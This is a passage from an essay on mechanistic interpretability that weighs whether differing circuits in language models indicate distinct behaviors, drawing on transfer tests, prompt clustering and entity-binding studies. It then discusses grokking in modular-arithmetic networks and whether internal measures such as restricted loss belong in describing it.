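The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, so the model seems to add numbers and keep track of objects in different ways. But the circuit from the mixture does as well on addition as the addition circuit, and better on entity binding than the binding circuit. Of its connections, 28 percent appear in both of the separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The mixture circuit is mostly two circuits joined, which can't be seen from its faithfulness.

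A circuit search on a mixed dataset can combine common mechanisms and miss rare ones because it ranks connections by their average scores. Suppose a connection scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every binding prompt. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the connection averages 0.4, which may still place it near the top of the ranking. If only one prompt in 20 is an addition problem, it averages 0.04 and will probably drop out.

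### Testing a circuit on other prompts

Nobody would call addition and entity binding one behavior, but a dataset for a single task could hide the same kind of mixture. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, for example by mentioning three people instead of two, but kept the relation between prompt and answer. They found a circuit for each variant and then ran transfer tests, which measure how well a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise in the scores. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

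| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve distinct mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are harder to interpret. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. The longer sum may need an extra step, and that would be no reason to think the model adds two numbers in a different way.

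In entity binding, circuits can change gradually with an object's position in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred steadily less well as the positions got further apart. Their overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, also fell steadily, from 0.60 to 0.76 for neighboring positions down to 0.41 for the first and eighth. A researcher who compared only the first and eighth positions might see two mechanisms, but there is no obvious point between them at which to split the behavior.

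### Grouping prompts before the search

Researchers can run a transfer test only on groups of prompts that they have thought of separating. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts automatically. For each prompt, their method lists the connections that account for 99 percent of the total importance score. It compresses each list into 20 numbers and puts prompts with similar numbers into the same cluster. It then runs an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

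When the researchers mixed indirect object prompts with copying prompts for GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. But it also split prompts from the same task, and not all of these splits corresponded to a difference in what the circuits could do. Two clusters contained mainly indirect object prompts with single letters in place of names, yet only one of the resulting circuits worked best on such prompts.

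Within single tasks, clustering the prompts separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, different clusters also produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs with random grouping. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

This is one reason Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms and test them. Another is that the results depend on choices such as the number of clusters. A standard statistical rule produced too many clusters within single tasks, so the researchers set the number to match the variants they had written. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know how many variants it contains. The importance scores are also only estimates of what each connection contributes.

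### Circuits that only look specialized

The copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues illustrates the opposite error, in which a search returns different circuits for one mechanism. They divided tokens into four bands by how often each occurs in the Pythia models' training text, and added a fifth set drawn from all four bands. They ran three searches per set on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

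Switching to another band changed the circuit only slightly more than repeating the search with fresh prompts from the same band did. The circuits at first looked specialized because, in every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer tokens were bigger. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

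The researchers then added the connections found in only one set's circuit to the connections common to all five. These extra connections improved accuracy on the other sets 81 to 97 percent as much as on the set they came from, whereas connections specialized for rare tokens should have done little for common ones. The connections found in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

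Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the activations for a prompt in one band with those for a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time, as it did within a band. They call the overall pattern "phantom specialization". A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed but transferred broadly.

Similar prompts can yield different circuits, probably because the model has several routes that can do the same work. The search algorithm removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. If either of two connections would be enough, the algorithm can remove one but then has to keep the other. A slight difference between prompts can decide which one it keeps.

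### Scoring connections or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections researchers leave intact. Suppose an attention head sends its output to three later components, and the search selects only one of those connections. Edge-level scoring ablates the other two. Source-level scoring leaves all three intact because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

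Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on the connections common to all five sets. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so in the largest model most of the measured performance came from connections outside the set they were testing.

Source-level scoring can make two different circuits identical. If one circuit contains the head's connection to the first component and another contains its connection to the second, the same three connections run in both tests. A transfer test at this level could therefore miss a difference between mechanisms.

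### A test with two known mechanisms

A study that finds no difference between mechanisms should show that its tests could have found one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to copy its answer from earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it has to answer from a fixed table it memorized during training.

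Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before the circuit search that the rules relied on different groups of components.

Their usual search and transfer tests detected the difference between the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and on average they hurt slightly.

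This is good evidence that the tests can detect distinct mechanisms, but not that they can do so in the case Colaço and the mechanists disagree about. Changing the cue changes the right answer, so Colaço could split this behavior without looking inside the model. A harder control would use two mechanisms that normally give the same answer. Researchers might train a model to continue repeated pairs of tokens, where some pairs are always the same and others vary. The model might answer the fixed pairs from memory and copy the rest, or it might learn to copy all of them. If it did use two mechanisms, the researchers could check whether transfer tests detected them.

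### Why the studies are compatible

Rai and colleagues found variants of a task whose circuits don't transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can do the same thing. Both can be right because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens fill a fixed pattern, while Rai and colleagues changed the pattern itself, for instance by adding a person or asking about a different position. Both teams studied copying, and their results agree there, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

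Their results also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. Pairs that failed to transfer in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, while pairs that transferred in both had 0.54. But in the largest Pythia model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only about 0.37 and still largely worked on each other's prompts. The two teams used different models and search algorithms, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a simple overlap cutoff would have misclassified some of these cases.

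The Pythia results are also a reason for caution about one-way transfer. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens were correct on 92.1 percent of prompts with more common tokens, but circuits for more common tokens were correct on only 71.7 percent of prompts with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. This explanation doesn't apply directly to Rai and colleagues' one-way pairs, because those circuits all contained the same share of connections. But the Pythia results do show that transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism.

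The studies could still conflict over token position. The search on the Pythia models treated each connection the same way at every position in the prompt. If a model used the same connection at different positions for common and rare tokens, the search would miss it, so the negative result doesn't rule out such differences.

### Many circuits for the same prompts

Different circuits are even weaker evidence of different behaviors if researchers can find several circuits for exactly the same prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly.

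Each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron. The researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to match them to the network's neurons. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

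XOR has only four possible combinations of inputs, so it would be absurd to split it into 85 behaviors. The problem also got worse in larger networks. The median number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found by starting from circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. But training one network on several functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

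Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, similarly found two circuits with little overlap for the indirect object task in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

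Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after damage. Their figures leave some room for doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name just 46 percent of the time, although more than 90 percent of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit therefore can't simply take over from the first. The search also adjusts the selection of connections until the score is high, so it may find combinations that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

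Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their result gives mechanists no reason to split the task. Both circuits do the same thing on the same prompts, so there aren't two groups of cases to separate.

### Consistency, specificity and stability

The number of mechanisms that researchers find also depends on the size of the parts they examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models, first using attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, then individual neurons within the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani measured how far a task's prompts rely on the same parts (consistency) and how much more a task depends on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits (specificity).

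Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task. With one common search method, a median of 89 percent of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. The pattern reversed for circuits made of neurons, where only about 4 percent of each prompt's circuit recurred this often, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating the others did.

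Craver's point that scientists have to choose a level of detail before they can count mechanisms clearly applies to circuits. A researcher who compared only heads and blocks might treat addition and science questions as one behavior, while one who compared only neurons might treat almost every addition problem as a separate behavior. Neither conclusion is sensible. The overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found that two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

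Researchers can remove some of this variation. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a search on many random subsets of the prompts and include a connection only if enough of the searches select it. This guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that the connection will stay in the circuit if someone adds, deletes or replaces a few prompts. For example, if each prompt has a 90 percent chance of being left out of a subset and more than 95 percent of the searches must agree, the guarantee covers up to five changes. On language tasks in GPT-2, this method produced circuits with up to 80 percent fewer connections and equal or better accuracy.

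A stable circuit can still combine two mechanisms. If a dataset contains 500 addition prompts and 500 binding prompts, five changes to the dataset barely affect the mixture, and almost every random subset contains both tasks. The method Anani and colleagues propose guards against accidents in the choice of prompts, but it would not necessarily reveal that two mechanisms had been lumped together.

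### From distinct mechanisms to distinct behaviors

Failed transfer is much better evidence of distinct mechanisms than a difference in connections. It is most convincing when it occurs in both directions, with edge-level scoring, and when repeated searches find much the same circuits. A mechanist could reasonably consider splitting the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found. But a transfer test can't supply the behavioral evidence that Colaço asks for, because it ablates most of the model's connections and so measures what a circuit does rather than what the intact model does.

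The Pythia models show that differences in behavior and differences inside a model do not always occur together. The smallest model copied the right token 30 percent of the time in the rarest band of tokens and 67 percent in the most common. This gap justifies adding to the description of the behavior that the model copies common tokens more reliably, even though Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. The larger models copied at least 92.9 percent of tokens correctly in every band, but they reached the answer in later layers when the tokens were rarer, an internal difference that had little effect on the output.

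Entity binding comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence. Earlier researchers had concluded that a model answers a question such as "What does Ann love?" by position. It works out that Ann is in, say, the second group and retrieves the food from that group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models also use two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the name "Ann". In the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer it set up earlier, which leads directly to the answer.

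To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of prompts for which each mechanism leads to a different answer:

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The first prompt asks what Tim loves and the second asks what Ann loves. The researchers ran the second prompt, saved the activations at its last token just before the model retrieved an answer, and inserted them into a run on the first prompt. If the activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", which comes second in the first prompt. If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

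Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups. In the model they examined most closely, position almost completely controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Some of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and many came from groups near the one that position pointed to. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched this model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

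These results don't fit the mechanists' splitting rule neatly. The three mechanisms work together on the same prompt, in proportions that change with position. The model doesn't seem to use one complete circuit for the middle of the list and another for the ends. This may be why the entity-binding circuits that Rai and colleagues studied transferred less well the further apart the positions were.

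For Colaço, the answers from nearby groups would be the most interesting result, because they suggest a distinctive kind of error. But these answers came from a model whose activations the researchers had replaced, and the intact model might make different mistakes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that imprecise information about position could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. This effect occurs in intact models, but they did not test the link.

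### An experiment that could decide

The binding results predict which mistakes an intact model should make. Researchers could give the model lists long enough to cause errors and ask about every position equally often. If its information about position is imprecise in the middle of the list, many wrong answers there should come from neighboring groups. In a list of 20 groups, a wrong answer chosen at random would come from one of the two neighbors about 11 percent of the time (2 in 19). If 50 percent of the wrong answers came from neighboring groups, imprecise position information would be a good explanation.

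The researchers could then change the names, for example by asking about Anna and putting someone called Hanna far away in the list. If the model relies partly on names when the person is in the middle of the list, Hanna's food should often appear as a wrong answer when Anna is there. It should appear much less often when Anna is first or last, because position is enough in those cases. The researchers could find this difference in what triggers an error without ablating anything. Nainani and colleagues used ordinary prompts in the same way when they repeated the recipient's name in the indirect object task.

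To learn about the mechanisms as well, the researchers would run edge-level transfer tests on the same lists and repeat the circuit search several times at each position to see how much the circuits vary by chance. They should write down their predictions first and use lists that were not used to find the mechanisms.

If transfer fails in both directions and the errors change sharply at some position, mechanists and Colaço would both have good reason to split the behavior. If the errors change gradually, a single description of how they depend on position would be more accurate than splitting the behavior in two. Mechanists and Colaço would disagree only if transfer fails but the model makes the same errors at every position and responds to the same triggers. Colaço would then keep one behavior, while a mechanist could still defend a split by showing that it predicts something else, such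 as which answers will change when a developer retrains part of the model.

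## Grokking and descriptions that include internal measurements

The revised descriptions of the indirect object task and entity binding still concern prompts and answers. Research on grokking, a delayed jump in a network's accuracy during training, raises the question of whether the description of a phenomenon may also include quantities that researchers can measure only once they know the mechanism. If so, they could describe a change as gradual even though it looks sudden in the network's outputs.

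### Grokking as first reported

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such calculations, including division modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from the examples how the symbols were related.

In the best-known run, the network trained on half the division table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1 million. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden rise "grokking". They found it typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, accuracy on training and held-out questions rose together.

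This characterization gives a feature (the late rise) and a condition (limited data). Anyone can check both without looking inside the network.

### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They applied weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

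By examining the weights and activations, they found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle, and combines two numbers using these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

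On a clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The right answer, 2, therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

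With 113 numbers, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For one value of w that the network uses, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but for another value it scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The network adds up five such waves, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. When they removed these frequencies from the logits, the network did no better than chance, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent.

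### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies of the finished network to study earlier stages of its training. They computed restricted loss by keeping only the key-frequency waves in the logits, plus a constant. When restricted loss is low, the addition circuit can already do the task alone. They computed excluded loss on the training pairs by removing only those waves from the logits. When excluded loss is high, the network depends on the circuit even for pairs it once memorized.

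They used these measures, along with the total size of the weights, to divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

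Accuracy on new pairs jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized material and the circuit is already in place. Before then, the network can answer incorrectly even though the circuit works. Suppose that on a new pair the circuit adds 4 to the right answer's score, but leftovers from memorization add 6 to a wrong answer's score, so the network chooses the wrong one. If the leftovers' contribution shrinks steadily from 6 to 3, the network switches to the right answer once that contribution drops below 4. If this happens at about the same time for most pairs, accuracy jumps.

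### Did the phenomenon change?

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual strengthening of the circuit followed by the removal of memorized components, "rather than being a sudden shift". One argument for calling grokking gradual is that a model can improve without its accuracy rising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 1 to 45 percent on every test question. Its accuracy can stay at zero throughout if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) also notes that grokking often looks less striking when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy.

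That argument doesn't fully explain this case, because the addition network's test loss also drops suddenly. The change looks gradual only when researchers isolate the key frequencies, and even restricted loss starts to fall at a different rate when grokking begins.

The opposing view is that test accuracy still rises as suddenly as before, and only the explanation has changed. Researchers still identify grokking by accuracy. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) counts a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both end at 95 percent or more, but test accuracy was below 50 percent when training accuracy first reached 95 percent. Nanda and colleagues themselves write in an appendix that the surprising aspect of grokking is the abrupt switch from memorization to generalization.

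The second view is more accurate. In Craver and Darden's terms, a characterization of a phenomenon leaves out how it comes about. The three phases explain how accuracy can jump, so they are not part of the characterization of that jump. The growth of the circuit is also a stable, repeatable pattern, which makes it a separate phenomenon.

However, "sudden" was never very precise. In the original division run, the rise may have taken several hundred thousand steps, and it looks steep partly because the steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The 95 percent criteria require a delay but not a jump. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which varies the problem size to see whether a smooth change could explain the results.

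### When an internal measurement belongs in a description

Medicine has a similar pair of phenomena in HIV infection and AIDS. Doctors defined AIDS by its illnesses in 1982, before anyone had identified HIV as the cause. They can now measure the virus in the blood of someone without symptoms, and they describe HIV infection as a long process that may end in AIDS. The amount of virus is a legitimate part of that description, although nobody could have measured it without knowing the cause. Doctors kept a separate name for the illness, so they don't have to say that AIDS itself begins on the day of infection.

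Some internal measurements also require more knowledge of the mechanism than others. Neuroscientists characterized long-term potentiation by the strength of synapses before they knew of any mechanism for it. Likewise, researchers can add up the squares of a network's weights without knowing how the network works. To calculate restricted loss, however, they need to know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also tried an intermediate measure, computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. This requires knowing only that the network uses frequencies, and it gave broadly similar results. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on modular addition and other tasks without analyzing the particular task, though they provide less information about the algorithm the network is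 learning.

Even a measure taken from the finished mechanism can fail to confirm the new description. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and apply them to earlier stages. Restricted loss is almost certain to be low at the end, because researchers choose the frequencies that work there. But it isn't guaranteed to start falling thousands of epochs before test loss does. The two could fall at the same time, and in at least one other task they nearly do.

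### Networks that learn a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied can learn another way to add. They call the original algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network places both numbers on a circle and finds the point halfway between them. The direction of that point from the center identifies the sum, but its distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

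A Pizza network uses the halfway point between a and b on a circle, which multiplies the score of every answer by an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On a clock face, 7 + 7, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all equal 2, and the factors are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. The last pair fails because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their halfway point is the center. Networks avoid this failure by using several circles. With one circle, a Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 percent, and with three it was 91.4 percent.

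Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy, and which one a network learns depends largely on how much it relies on attention. Restricted loss would not distinguish the two, because it keeps only waves that depend on the sum and so replaces the extra factor with its average, about 0.64. A low restricted loss is therefore evidence that a network uses certain frequencies, but not that it adds angles as the Clock does. Many networks may not fit either description, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

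Colaço would have no reason to split modular addition into two behaviors if accuracy were the only measure. But the two kinds of network differ in their logits, since a Pizza network favors the right answer more strongly when the two numbers are close together on its circles. Someone who wants to predict the network's confidence therefore has a reason to describe the two kinds separately.

### Whether the phases hold elsewhere

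In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained similar transformers to add modulo 97. In the 29 runs that grokked, the network memorized its training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy reached 95 percent only after 6,500 to 21,000 steps. Before this jump, each weight matrix needed at least 27 to 53 independent directions to keep the network's outputs within 10 percent of their original values. Afterward, 8 to 13 were enough, a sign of cleanup.

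An internal change that accompanies grokking does not necessarily cause it. Mehendale and Chopra found that the weights compressed fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent. Forcing the weights into fewer directions from the start did not speed up grokking. Limiting the directions available for representing the numbers prevented it in 15 of 20 runs.

Training divides into different stages in other networks. A simpler network in the same study went through four stages, including one long after its test accuracy became perfect, and it grokked without weight decay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization followed by two stages of generalization. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, and their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularization. But the original division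 run also had no weight decay, so the three phases may not describe even the first example of grokking.

The clearest exception is in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026), where a network has to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. Lin and Wang adapted restricted and excluded loss to this task and applied them to four runs in which the network generalized at least 5,000 epochs after learning the training data. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, so by this measure there was almost no hidden progress.

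Something was changing inside the network, though. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points in training. Early on, the effects on when the network generalized followed no clear pattern. From about 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 90 percent, stronger weight decay consistently made the network generalize sooner. A researcher who had defined grokking to include falling restricted loss would have had to exclude these runs and could never have found a counterexample to the three phases.

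The same definition would exclude cases that have no such circuit. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late generalization in linear regression, among other methods. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a delayed, abrupt improvement in networks that cannot memorize their training data, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena with different mechanisms. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that delayed improvements came at different times for different groups of data during a language model's pretraining, with no single moment of grokking.

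These findings favor continuing to describe grokking in terms of accuracy, and using internal measures to describe how particular networks learn particular tasks. The kinesin researchers could use torque as a criterion because they could look for it in any kinesin molecule, however it walked. Restricted loss, however, can't be defined until someone has worked out what the network computes.

### How the new description does on the four tests

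Nanda and colleagues were mostly open about the change. They plotted the ordinary losses beside the new measures and said in an appendix that they were using "grokking" more narrowly than Power and colleagues had. But their summary contrasts grokking with "a sudden shift", which makes it easy to miss that test loss still drops suddenly.

They also saw the same phases in four more networks with different random starting weights from the one in which they found the circuit, though circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The later runs modulo 97 add some independent support for the cleanup phase in modular addition, but the odd-and-even task is evidence against extending the phases to grokking in general.

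Researchers have used the idea of competing circuits to predict new behavior. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay favors whichever circuit produces strong logits with smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights as the training set grows, but a general rule does not. A network that has grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalize if researchers continue training it on a small enough dataset, and it did. Near the dataset size at which the two circuits are evenly matched, some networks reached only middling test accuracy. Users could observe both results without measuring anything inside the network.

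Nanda and colleagues' measures show progress before the jump, but the researchers acknowledge that these measures cannot predict when it will come. They speculate that the jump is abrupt because each part of a circuit becomes more useful as the other parts improve, which would make learning accelerate.
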